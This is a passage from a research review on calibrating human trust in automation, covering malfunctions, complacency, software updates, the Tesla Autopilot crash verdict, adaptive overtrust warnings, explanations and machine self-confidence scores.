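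| | Before the malfunction | Just after | One manoeuvre later | After the last manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Malfunction** | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| **No malfunction** | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |

The malfunction lowered trust in the car by about 0.6 points, but trust returned to its earlier level after one successful manoeuvre. A second experiment, with 47 people, had a similar result among those who hadn't learned about possible malfunctions beforehand. Their trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13, then rose to 5.96 by the end.

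Trust also dipped from about 5.5 to 5.3 when the car reached a limit of its design and asked the driver to take over, but trust then recovered. Trust fell further after another such request near the end of the first experiment and hadn't recovered by the last rating. The car was working as designed both times, but people still learned something about what it could not do.

The drivers' trust recovered after the malfunction, though they had seen only three more successful manoeuvres. This was hardly any evidence that the car had become more reliable, since a car that malfunctioned in one manoeuvre in seven would manage three in a row 63% of the time. But they had also seen it fail safely, which is a good reason to worry less about the next failure. A general trust rating doesn't show whether drivers believe failures are rare or believe they are harmless.

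Repeated failures are harder to forgive. Wadley (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot made three mistakes and then tried to regain people's trust with apologies, denials, explanations or promises, none of which fully restored it. That seems reasonable, since a robot's promise gives people little reason to trust it when it has just made three mistakes.

In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), people's trust in a robot fell after a period without errors and rose after it failed, both contrary to the researchers' expectations. One result from about 40 people doesn't overturn the general pattern, but it is a reason not to treat every change in a trust score as a response to reliability.

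### Would a less reliable system be easier to learn?

If failures are more informative than successes, people might learn a system's limits sooner when it fails more often. Rodriguez's doctoral dissertation, *"Good Enough" Agents* (2023), tested whether less than ideal reliability leads to better calibrated trust. In the most relevant experiment, 119 people decided whether to send or reject packages in a simulated warehouse, shown on a screen or in virtual reality. A robot sounded an alarm when it classified a package as wrong. Each person handled 24 packages with each of four robots, which were right 100%, 91%, 75% and 50% of the time. After every 12 packages, they saw a report on their own decisions.

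The results give the idea little support. Trust rose with reliability, but so did people's scores, and Rodriguez's table of findings lists reduced calibration for the 75% robot, which was meant to be "good enough". People also had trouble telling the robots apart. When they ranked all four from best to worst, the average ranks were 2.17 for the perfect robot, 2.18 for the 91% robot, 2.68 for the 75% robot and 2.95 for the 50% robot. Random guessing would have given each robot an average of 2.5. The 91% robot made only two errors in 24 packages, so it isn't surprising that people couldn't tell it from the perfect one.

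Rodriguez found more encouraging results with systems that recommend options to users. In two experiments with over 500 people each, giving people explanations and control over the recommendations could lead them to trust the recommendations too much, but poorer recommendations reduced this effect.

There is better evidence that people learn a system's weaknesses when it fails often. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026), 24 people observed a model that, in some blocks, handled one letter worse than another. When the model was right 60% of the time overall, they trusted it significantly more on the letter it handled better. When it was right 90% of the time, they trusted it about equally on both. At 60% accuracy, the model makes four times as many errors as at 90%, so observers have more chances to notice a pattern.

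Deliberately making a working system less reliable would still usually do more harm than good. Suppose a system is right 91% of the time and users catch 20% of its errors. About 7% of its outputs are then uncaught errors. If the designers lower its reliability to 75%, users have to catch 71% of the errors to keep that figure the same. Rodriguez suggests using such imperfect systems in training instead, where the extra errors do no harm.

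### Complacency

A long run of successes gives people a reason to check less. Suppose an undetected error costs 1,000, and a check costs 10 and catches every error. Checking is worthwhile as long as the failure rate is above 1%. A user who starts with no idea of the failure rate might estimate it after n successes and no failures as

1 ÷ (n + 2)

Suppose a user estimates a system's failure rate with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start. After 99 successes with no failures, her estimate drops just below 1% and she stops checking.

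Her decision is sensible given her best estimate, but 99 successes justify only 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. If the rate is 3%, she now loses an average of 30 per use to save 10. And if she can see errors only by checking, she will never find out. Such complacency is the opposite of giving up on a tool after a bad start, but whether people stop checking a system or stop using it, they no longer get the evidence that would correct them.

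In this example, she can remedy the problem by checking one output in ten at random, at an average cost of only 1 per use. If the system later deteriorates until it is wrong 20% of the time, she will catch an error after about 50 uses, on average. She will miss about nine errors before then, which may be acceptable for a spelling checker but not for a drug-dosing system.

To explain their results, Holland and Neyedli suggest that people who began with a perfect aid became complacent, so they stopped judging it critically and didn't react when it got worse. This is possible, but they inferred it mainly from accuracy following the aid's reliability, which would happen even if people had accepted the same share of its advice throughout. To show complacency, researchers need to directly measure how people monitor the aid.

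Attention can also lapse for reasons unrelated to trust. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), people trusted an automated system significantly less when it was less reliable, but their minds wandered about as often. If that is typical, persuading operators to trust a system less won't necessarily make them watch it more closely. Giving them shorter shifts or a more active role might help more.

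### Weeks of use, and software updates

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, while people use real systems for years. Renata and Lee (2026), in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, point out that studies of individual and team trust in automation typically last only hours or days. Existing research assumes that people who start with different levels of trust reach similar levels over time. Renata and Lee argue that this may not happen on long missions such as deep-space exploration. Team members influence each other, so small early differences could lead two similar crews to quite different levels of trust. Their argument rests on a model, and nobody has yet tested it on a deep-space crew.

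*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis from Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a similar gap in AI research, much of which measures trust at single moments, often in simplified or static settings. The longer studies mostly describe trust growing with use. Studies of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, found that drivers trusted it more after their first days and weeks with it. Yu and colleagues found that trust also changes more slowly as people become familiar with a system. This stability is useful while the system stays the same, because one unlucky failure shouldn't outweigh a long record, but it becomes a problem when the system changes.

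Software updates can change a system overnight. Suppose a driver makes five trips a day and her car gets a software update every month. She makes about 150 trips with each version, too few to establish a failure rate below 1% even if nothing goes wrong. If it snows on 2% of her trips, she drives each version in snow about three times. A version that failed on one snowy trip in ten would complete all three without a failure 73% of the time.

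She needn't discard everything she has learned whenever the version number changes. Her record of the car's steering still holds if the update changed only the radio, but the old record is much weaker evidence if the update replaced the software that recognises obstacles. Most users can't tell which kind of update they have received unless the developer tells them, so an unannounced update puts them in the same position as Hutchinson's students, who had to work out from the aid's results that it had changed.

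When should operators retrain after an update? A simple answer is whenever the update changes what they ought to do and they wouldn't discover this safely by themselves. Take the inspection drone again, which is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 70% in rain, compared with 90% for a human inspector. Its owner has learned to send the drone in clear weather and the inspector in rain. Here is how three possible updates would affect her:

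| Update | Should she change what she does? | Would ordinary use reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in rain rises from 70% to 80% | No, the inspector is still better | No, but it doesn't matter |
| Accuracy in rain rises from 70% to 95% | Yes, she should send the drone in rain | No, because she never sends it in rain |
| Accuracy in clear weather falls from 98% to 85% | Yes, she should send the inspector | Yes, but only after some errors |

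In the second case, she will get about ten fewer correct inspections in every 1,000 jobs while she keeps her old rule, and more experience under that rule won't correct this. In the third, if she learns at the slow rate of 0.03 and sees the result of every job, her estimate will take about 32 jobs to fall below the inspector's 90%. Over those jobs, the drone will probably make only one or two more errors than the inspector would have. That is tolerable for roof inspections, but operators of a system that flies passengers or gives drugs to patients need to know about the change before they first use the new version.

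## Teaching and warning people about a system's limits

Operators can't know what has changed in a new version before they first use it unless someone tells them. Before people use a system, its developer chooses its name, what to write about its limits and what practice to offer. While people are using it, the system can warn them when they seem to be relying on it too much. A fatal crash in Florida and the lawsuit that followed involved most of these methods.

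### The Autopilot verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a rural road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered the car within its lane and kept its distance from traffic ahead. It also limited the speed to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo suffered severe injuries.

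McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much," according to WLRN's *Miami jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025). He said he had believed the car would warn him and brake if it saw something in front of it. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

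The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued before the trial, records that McGee thought Autopilot would stop for a parked car. He accepted that he had known it did not make the car self-driving, would not stop at stop signs and could not stop in every situation. The order also records that the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither alerted him to them nor applied the emergency brakes. In Lee and See's terms, his trust lacked functional specificity. Reminding him that he was responsible for driving would have told him nothing new.

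The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people, and that other carmakers use terms such as "driver assist" so that drivers don't rely on the technology too much. He also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and for not switching it off as soon as they showed signs of distraction. Tesla's lawyer replied that the company tells drivers to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel. He argued that the dropped phone caused the crash, because McGee had driven through the same junction 30 or 40 times without crashing.

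Those earlier trips are weak evidence for either side. They would show how Autopilot responded to a parked car only if one had been in the way and McGee had left Autopilot to deal with it. But they may have made him more confident in Autopilot than was justified.

Tesla had warned its drivers. The owner's manual, which drivers read on the touchscreen, described the steering function as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". Each time drivers switched the function on, the car displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel. About a minute before the crash, it displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while McGee overrode its speed limit. The car also penalised inattentive driving with "strikeouts". McGee received 23 in three months, and often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. On his last drive,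 he had received one strikeout and five audible warnings before the crash.

These warnings had two weaknesses. The manual ruled out roads like this one, but the car let him use Autopilot there, so his experience contradicted the text. And the chimes concerned his attention and gave no information about what Autopilot would do if a parked car was in the way. Stempel (2025) reported that the judge let the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers go to trial partly because the risks might be hard to find in the touchscreen manual.

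The verdict doesn't establish that the name caused McGee's overtrust. The judge had dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial. There was no evidence that McGee had seen Tesla's commercial with the line "The car is driving itself", although he had probably watched online videos about the car, including one of people driving hands-free. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies the main complaints about the design as that it didn't restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and that it monitored drivers poorly. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot, and drivers without it have also crashed at that junction. To measure a name's effect on trust, researchers would have to give people the same system under different names.

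Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw the verdict out, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Buyers who complained about Tesla's marketing have had less success. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had allowed customers in California to bring class actions over the company's self-driving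 claims.

### Showing people the limits in advance

A clearer manual might have helped McGee, but clear information about a system's limits doesn't always have the effect its writers expect. Ventura and colleagues, who had 418 participants rate an AI's predictions about skin lesions, also varied what people saw before they started. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw two examples each: two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

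People who had seen this weakness trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples:

| What people saw before starting | Average trust in each prediction (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, and the effect of small distortions | 73 |

Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and it remained so after the researchers accounted for people's general readiness to trust AI and their knowledge of AI and skin cancer. Estimates of the AI's accuracy followed the same pattern, at 69% and 75%.

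The demonstration of distortions had little effect on trust in either direction, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped it would make people more careful. The fairer comparison is between the last group and the group that saw one of each, because they differed only in the demonstration. The gap between them was about two points and could easily be chance. The last group did trust the system more than the first, perhaps because admitting a weakness made the developer seem honest, but it also received more information of every kind, so this difference doesn't show that admitting a weakness increases trust.

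It is also unclear whether the extra trust was a mistake, because average trust in every group was close to the accuracy people had experienced. Ventura and colleagues predicted that disclosing limits would calibrate trust best. They consider this prediction partly confirmed, but the differences they found were inconsistent across benchmarks. They also did not find that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

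They conclude that the particular predictions people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The set of predictions explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the benchmarks, while the introduction explained about 3%. However, much of that 31% may be an artefact. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70 whatever they saw, those who saw a set in which the AI was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and those who saw a set in which it was right 90% of the time would be 20 points off. The set would then explain all the variation, even though nobody had noticed any difference in quality. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

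The participants never had to act on a prediction, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure changes what people do. A patient who learns that blurring can mislead the AI might take a sharper photograph, which would be useful even if her trust rating stayed the same.

### Practising on the cases where a system fails

Drivers could also practise on edge cases, the unusual situations in which automation is likely to fail. McGee could have watched a simulated car detect a parked vehicle and drive into it. That would have contradicted his specific false belief, which the general warnings did not.

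Practice could also save a great deal of time. A driver who rarely sees snow might need about 1,450 trips on the road, 29 of them in snow, to have a good chance of discovering that her car fails on one snowy trip in ten. In a simulator, she could do only the 29 snowy trips, which would take a little over seven hours at 15 minutes each.

A trainer could save more time by choosing the failures deliberately, but this can make them seem more common than they are. If half the practice drives end in failure, a driver who judges by how often she has seen the car fail will expect it to fail on half of her snowy trips and may never use it in snow. The trainer should therefore teach her to recognise the situation and tell her separately how often the car fails in it. Edge-case training also works only when users can recognise the situations where the system fails. Drivers can learn to recognise snow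 or a stationary vehicle, but users have no such cue when a chatbot answers three questions correctly and fails on a fourth, almost identical one.

So far the case for edge-case training rests more on argument than on trials with drivers. Rodriguez suggested training people with deliberately imperfect systems but did not test the idea. Tesla gave McGee no extra training in response to his strikeouts, so his crash doesn't test it either. The skin-lesion experiment is somewhat discouraging, since people who saw two unconfident predictions had much the same trust as those who saw two confident ones. But they only looked at two examples and did not practise with feedback. A proper trial would put trained and untrained drivers through situations that the car can and can't handle. The training works if trained drivers take over more often than untrained drivers when the car is about to fail, and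 no more often when it isn't.

### Warning people only when they rely too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed a method of warning people during use, and only when they seem to need it. Nobody has to fill in a questionnaire, because the method infers overtrust from people's choices. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how likely the machine is to do the current task correctly (p) and how likely the person is to do it correctly by hand (h).
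2. Observe whether she chooses the machine. If she does, infer that she expects it to do better than she would.
3. If she chooses the machine when h is greater than p, count that choice as overtrust.
4. If her current choice counts as overtrust, and so does at least one of her previous two, show her a cue.

The reverse rule detects undertrust, when a person works by hand although the machine would do better.

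Okamura and Yamada tested the method with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or examined a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability dropped to 50%, while people who examined the photographs themselves were right about 86% of the time. An indicator on the screen showed the drone's current reliability throughout.

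The analysis included 116 of the 194 people recruited online, those who had inspected enough checkpoints. One group received no cues. The others saw or heard one of four cues when the method detected overtrust: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, the written message "This choice might not be a good idea", or a cartoon drone with expressive eyes. The storm figures below come from checkpoints 10 to 15, after the cues began.

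| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without a cue hardly changed their behaviour, although they could see the storm, hear the thunder and read the drone's reliability on the screen. All four groups with cues switched to manual inspection significantly more often in the storm than in good weather, but only the group given the written message switched significantly more often than the group without a cue.

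The written message also helped people find potholes. Okamura and Yamada assessed this with d′, a measure of how well someone tells a signal from its absence, where 0 is pure guessing. In the storm, d′ was significantly higher with the message (0.92) than without a cue (0.38). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, but the figures are about what the change in behaviour would produce. If people are right on 86% of manual inspections and the drone is right on 50% of automatic ones, inspecting 63% by hand gives 73% correct overall, and inspecting 22% by hand gives 58%. With only six checkpoints per person, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size.

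The result warrants caution. The researchers excluded 40% of the people they recruited, mostly for steering the drone off course, which left groups of 18 to 29 people. The experiment also covered only overtrust. Okamura and Yamada defined a rule for undertrust but did not test it.

The inference in the second step can fail as well. The researchers estimated that a manual inspection took 15 seconds and an automatic one took 10, plus 10 seconds to reach each checkpoint. A participant could therefore inspect at most 14 of the required 22 checkpoints by hand within the time limit, so some may have chosen the drone to save time. Okamura and Yamada suggest adjusting h for such preferences. A person may also misjudge her own accuracy. If she correctly thinks the drone is right half the time in a storm, but wrongly thinks that she would be right only 40% of the time, the method will diagnose overtrust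 when the real problem is that she underestimates herself. The cue would still push her towards the better choice, but telling her how well she does by hand would correct her mistake.

The first step is the hardest outside a laboratory. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves, so they knew exactly when people should stop using automatic inspection. A developer who knew this could disable the feature in storms, just as Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. A cue makes more sense when the developer's estimate of reliability is uncertain and the person may have information the system lacks.

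### Estimating both sides while the system runs

A more ambitious approach estimates trust and trustworthiness separately and compares them continuously. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that does this. The user accepts or rejects each answer and rates, among other things, its reliability and predictability. Software combines these responses into an estimate of trust between 0 and 1, with the decision to accept or reject counting for about 85%. It also estimates the chatbot's trustworthiness, raising or lowering that estimate as evidence about the answers comes in. If the two estimates differ by more than a set threshold, the software diagnoses overtrust and displays a warning, or diagnoses undertrust and displays an encouragement.

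Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, producing 144 recorded steps. A hidden researcher did much of the work that the software would eventually do. The researcher deliberately added flaws to some answers, requested corrections or explanations of others, and scored how serious each event was.

The warning for overtrust was "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." When it appeared without a correction or explanation, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps (81%). When the software classified trust as well calibrated and showed no warning, estimated trust stayed the same on 19 of 29 steps (66%). Warnings weren't randomly assigned, but these results give no sign that the warning changed trust.

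Corrections narrowed the gap on all six overtrust steps where the researcher used them, which made them look far more successful. They did so by raising the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, and the researcher counted each correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour. Users' trust rose on three of the six steps. Correcting an answer is a good way to deal with overtrust, but it doesn't teach the user when to doubt the next one.

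The diagnoses were often doubtful. The chatbot's trustworthiness started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general test of knowledge, while users' initial trust averaged 0.658. All 15 people therefore counted as undertrusting before they had used the chatbot, and the message for undertrust told them that they could rely on it. In one legal session, the widest gap appeared when the researcher recorded a flaw in an answer that the user had not yet seen. The software diagnosed overtrust before she could react, and her trust fell at the next step. The thresholds were also a problem. Ding and colleagues set the strictest one for legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, but the software stepped in least often there because the gaps were smaller.

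Ding and colleagues report these faults and present their work as a test of a design, not of its effect on users. Nobody has yet tested whether such software can judge a chatbot's trustworthiness without a hidden researcher's help, or whether people who use it make better decisions. To find out, researchers would have to assign warnings, corrections and explanations at random and check users' decisions against known answers.

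### Why one warning worked and others didn't

A 2023 survey of trust calibration research by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller draws two distinctions that help in comparing these results. Information can be static (the same for everyone) or adaptive (adjusted to the situation or the user). It can also cover either what a system can do or how it works.

Adaptive warnings are not always effective. Okamura and Yamada's written pothole message worked, but McGee carried on after repeated chimes and 23 strikeouts, and CRiDiT's users mostly ignored a warning with adaptive timing but fixed wording. The warnings' content may explain some of the difference. The pothole message came straight after a particular choice and implied an obvious alternative, inspecting the next road by hand. Okamura and Yamada likewise suggest that a cue should show people what they could do next. Users almost certainly know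 already that "the system can make mistakes", and the only thing they can do in response to that warning is check everything.

How often a warning is justified probably matters too. The pothole cue appeared only when manual inspection was better, whereas CRiDiT found something wrong on 72% of steps, partly because of its starting values. People have good reason to ignore an alarm that is on most of the time. The pothole experiment also lasted less than ten minutes, while McGee had three months to get used to the chimes. These systems differ in so many ways that no single explanation is certain, but a developer who copies the pothole message should test whether it still works after several weeks.

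### When explanations raise trust and nothing else

Explanations are the main way to tell people about a system's process, and they often make people trust it more. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations increased trust without reliably improving decisions. In the CRiDiT sessions, 10 steps had explanations that added information without changing the answer, and trust rose after 7 of them. The software had already diagnosed overtrust on four of the 10 steps. On those four, the explanation raised trust three times and narrowed the gap between trust and reliability only once.

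An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Suppose a user accepts 70% of an AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the AI adds an equally fluent explanation to every answer, and this persuades her to accept half of the answers she would otherwise have rejected, she will accept 85% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. If the explanations instead include a source she can look up, she can confirm many of the right answers and catch many of the wrong ones.

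| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 |
| **Fluent explanation** | 68 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 74 |
| **Checkable explanation** | 68 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 84 |

The fluent explanation makes her worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between her acceptance rates for the two shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15, and she accepts six more wrong answers. Her good decisions still rise from 68 to 74, because most of the additional answers she accepts are right. A researcher who measured only trust and final accuracy would call the explanation a success, even though it does more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

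The skin-lesion AI shows how an explanation can make an unreliable prediction convincing. The AI provided a map of the parts of the photograph that most influenced its prediction. In one case it gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100, and 90% of the map overlapped with an expert's outline of the lesion. Both results looked reassuring, but the reliability score, which measures how closely a photograph resembles those the AI was trained on, was only 11 out of 100. An AI can use the right part of a photograph and still get the prediction wrong, so a user who judges it by the map may trust it most when she should be careful.

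Explanations are therefore most likely to help users tell correct answers from wrong ones when errors show up in the explanation and the user has the knowledge and time to spot them. A quotation that the user can search for meets these conditions, as does a calculation with its steps written out. A general account of how a model works usually doesn't, because it is the same for every answer. Designers can also require people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which overreliance on AI was less common when people had to do this.

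### Does lowering trust calibrate anyone?

A warning can also fail by making people trust a system less whether or not it is working well. Suppose a drone does half of its jobs in good weather, where it is right 90% of the time, and half in storms, where it is right 50% of the time. Its user trusts it at 90% in both conditions, and a general warning lowers her trust to 70% in both.

| | Trust in good weather | Trust in storms | Average gap | Average size of error |
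|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the warning** | 90% | 90% | +20 points | 20 points |
| **After a general warning** | 70% | 70% | 0 | 20 points |
| **If she learns about storms** | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The warning halves her overtrust in storms but makes her undertrust the system by the same amount in good weather, so the two errors cancel out and her average gap falls to zero.

A general warning may still improve her decisions. Suppose she is right 80% of the time by hand and always picks whichever option she trusts more. The warning makes her switch from always using the drone to always working by hand, which raises her accuracy from 70% to 80%. If she had learned about storms, she would get 85% of inspections right. But if storms affect only one job in ten, the warning lowers her accuracy from 86% to 80%. With these figures, a general warning is worth giving only if storms affect more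 than a quarter of jobs, and even then it doesn't calibrate her trust.

Okamura and Yamada's cue is better than a general warning in one respect, because it appeared only in the storm. But the people who saw it may simply have done what it suggested without learning to judge the drone themselves, which would leave them no better off on a day when the cue failed to appear. The weather in the experiment never improved again, so nobody knows whether they had learned how storms affect the drone and would have gone back to it once the sky cleared, or had merely come to distrust it and would have kept inspecting by hand.

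## Systems that report their own proficiency

Okamura and Yamada could time their warnings well because they had set the drone's reliability themselves. Outside a laboratory, someone has to estimate how reliable a system will be on a given task, and one option is for the system to calculate this itself. For example, a driver would need about 15,000 ordinary trips to establish how her car handles snow. If the car had a good simulation of itself, it could run 10,000 simulated trips in snow before she set off and show her the outcomes.

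Machines have long reported simple facts about their own condition. The notice on the Royal Majesty's receiver was one example, but an officer who saw it would still have had to work out what it meant for the ship. Researchers are now trying to build systems that estimate how well they will do a particular task, in words that a user can act on.

### Five scores for a delivery truck

Hutchins and colleagues introduced the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015 for a system's estimates of its own proficiency, but experts had to set the values by hand for each situation. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues describe a way to calculate them automatically. They call it Factorized Machine Self-Confidence because it gives a separate numerical score to each part of the system's decision-making.

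The running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. Roadside sensors give some idea of where the gang is. A dispatcher who doesn't know how the truck's software works decides whether to send the truck. The software treats the trip as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices under uncertainty. This description lists the possible positions of the truck and the gang, the moves available, the probability of each result and a reward or penalty for each step. A program called a solver then looks for the plan with the highest expected total reward.

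| Factor | Question | What could lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the software turn the user's wishes into the right goals? | The dispatcher changes her priorities and the software may have misread them |
| Model and data validity | Does its model of the world match what happens? | The model describes the gang's movements too coarsely |
| Solver quality | Is its planning method good enough for this task? | The solver has time to try only a few plans |
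| Outcome assessment | If the truck follows its plan, will the results be acceptable? | The gang can block the only road to the customer |
| Historical performance | How did it do on similar tasks? | It has never made this delivery before |

Israelsen and colleagues have working methods for solver quality and outcome assessment, but the other three factors are still mostly ideas. For example, a complete score for user intent would have to show when the software's goals omit something the dispatcher cares about, and they know of no technique that can do this.

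### Turning simulated runs into a score

To assess outcomes, the software simulates the trip many times and compares each result with a standard that the user sets. It calculates the average gain above the standard and the average shortfall below it, each averaged over all runs. In its simplest form, the score is

score = (gain − shortfall) ÷ (gain + shortfall)

This runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the standard.

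Suppose the truck earns 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and loses 100 for each step on the road. In 100 simulated runs, it arrives after four steps 70 times, for a total of 600 points each time. The gang catches it after three steps in the other 30 runs, for a total of −1,300. If the dispatcher will accept any total above zero, the score is

gain = 0.70 × 600 = 420

shortfall = 0.30 × 1,300 = 390

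score = (420 − 390) ÷ (420 + 390) ≈ 0.04

If she instead requires at least 400 points, which means arriving within six steps, the gain falls to 140, the shortfall rises to 510 and the score drops to −0.57, even though the truck, the roads and the gang are the same.

The score is not a probability of success, so a dispatcher who read 0.04 as a 4% chance would badly undertrust a truck that arrives in 70% of runs. Very different risks can also produce the same score. A truck that gains 100 points in half of its runs and loses 100 in the other half scores zero, as does one that gains 100 points in 99 runs out of 100 and loses 9,900 in the last. The second truck might be acceptable for delivering doughnuts, but it should not carry passengers.

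Israelsen and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and suggest calculating the score against several standards. Another version of the score counts how often the truck meets the standard, but not by how much. With a 70% chance of success, that score is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, which a program can convert back to 70%. Showing a dispatcher the probability of success and the size of the possible loss together would probably help more than either score.

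Outcome assessment also takes the truck's plan as given. In one simulation on an easy road network, the solver stopped before it had found a good plan, and the outcome score was −1. A dispatcher who saw only that score might blame the roads and cancel the delivery, when the truck just needed more computing time. The solver-quality score helps distinguish a difficult road network from a poor plan. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to calculate it. Engineers run a slow but trusted solver on many sample tasks beforehand and train a statistical model to predict its results. The truck can then compare its own plan with that prediction without running the slow solver again.

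### Do people make better decisions with the scores?

Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, summarise an experiment in which 255 people recruited online decided, for each of 40 deliveries, whether to send a truck that a gang might catch. Participants lost many points if the gang caught the truck and a few if they cancelled the delivery. Those who saw the outcome and solver scores expressed in words earned more points. Their stated trust rose slightly, and they took about as long to decide.

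Israelsen and colleagues take the small rise in trust as a sign of reasonable calibration, because the task was hard and the truck often failed. But average trust could rise slightly even with many individual errors. The points are better evidence, since participants could earn more only by distinguishing trips that would succeed from trips that wouldn't.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 online participants each guide a simulated robot to a goal across a grid about 30 squares long and 7 wide. Participants could see only the obstacles near the robot and the areas it had already explored. At any time they could drive by hand, let the robot drive or abandon the task. Driving into a crater meant failure. Debris pushed the robot onto a neighbouring square, but only when it was driving itself.

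Before each task, the robot ran 100 simulations and converted its outcome score into one of five ratings, from "very bad" to "very good". The screen then showed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." The researchers varied three things:

- **Accuracy of the reports.** Some participants saw ratings based on the simulations, and others saw ratings chosen at random.
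- **Quality of the driving.** Some had a robot that followed its plan. Others had one that ignored the plan about half the time and moved at random.
- **Presence of reports.** Everyone did some groups of tasks with reports and some without.

To measure reliance, the researchers counted who made each move:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) ÷ (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the control proportion is (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.5. It is 1 if the robot does all the driving and −1 if the person does.

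Participants did significantly more of the driving when the simulations produced a rating of "bad" or "very bad" than when the rating was "good" or "very good". But they also tended to follow the random reports. Conlon and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that the reports aligned trust with the robot's proficiency. People's reliance followed whatever the reports stated, so it matched the robot's proficiency only as far as the reports were accurate.

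Even the simulation-based reports were probably too favourable for the robot that drove badly. As the paper describes them, the simulations assumed that the robot would follow its plan, but this robot often moved at random.

The one improvement in performance was that tasks ended in failure significantly less often with simulation-based reports than with no reports, although the effect was modest. (The paper gives an effect size of 0.22, measured as Cramér's V, but the published test result works out at about 0.15.) People also abandoned more tasks when they had reports. Giving up on a hopeless task is a good decision, but it means successes may not have risen as much as failures fell.

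Simulation-based reports hardly changed stated trust. Participants rated the robot's reliability and capability slightly higher with them, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.25 and 0.06). The quality of the driving had a far larger effect, of about one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people answered the questionnaire with the robot's driving in mind, not its reports. A simpler explanation is that changes in trust may have cancelled out, because good reports should raise trust before easy tasks and lower it before hard ones, and participants filled in the questionnaire only after a group of four tasks.

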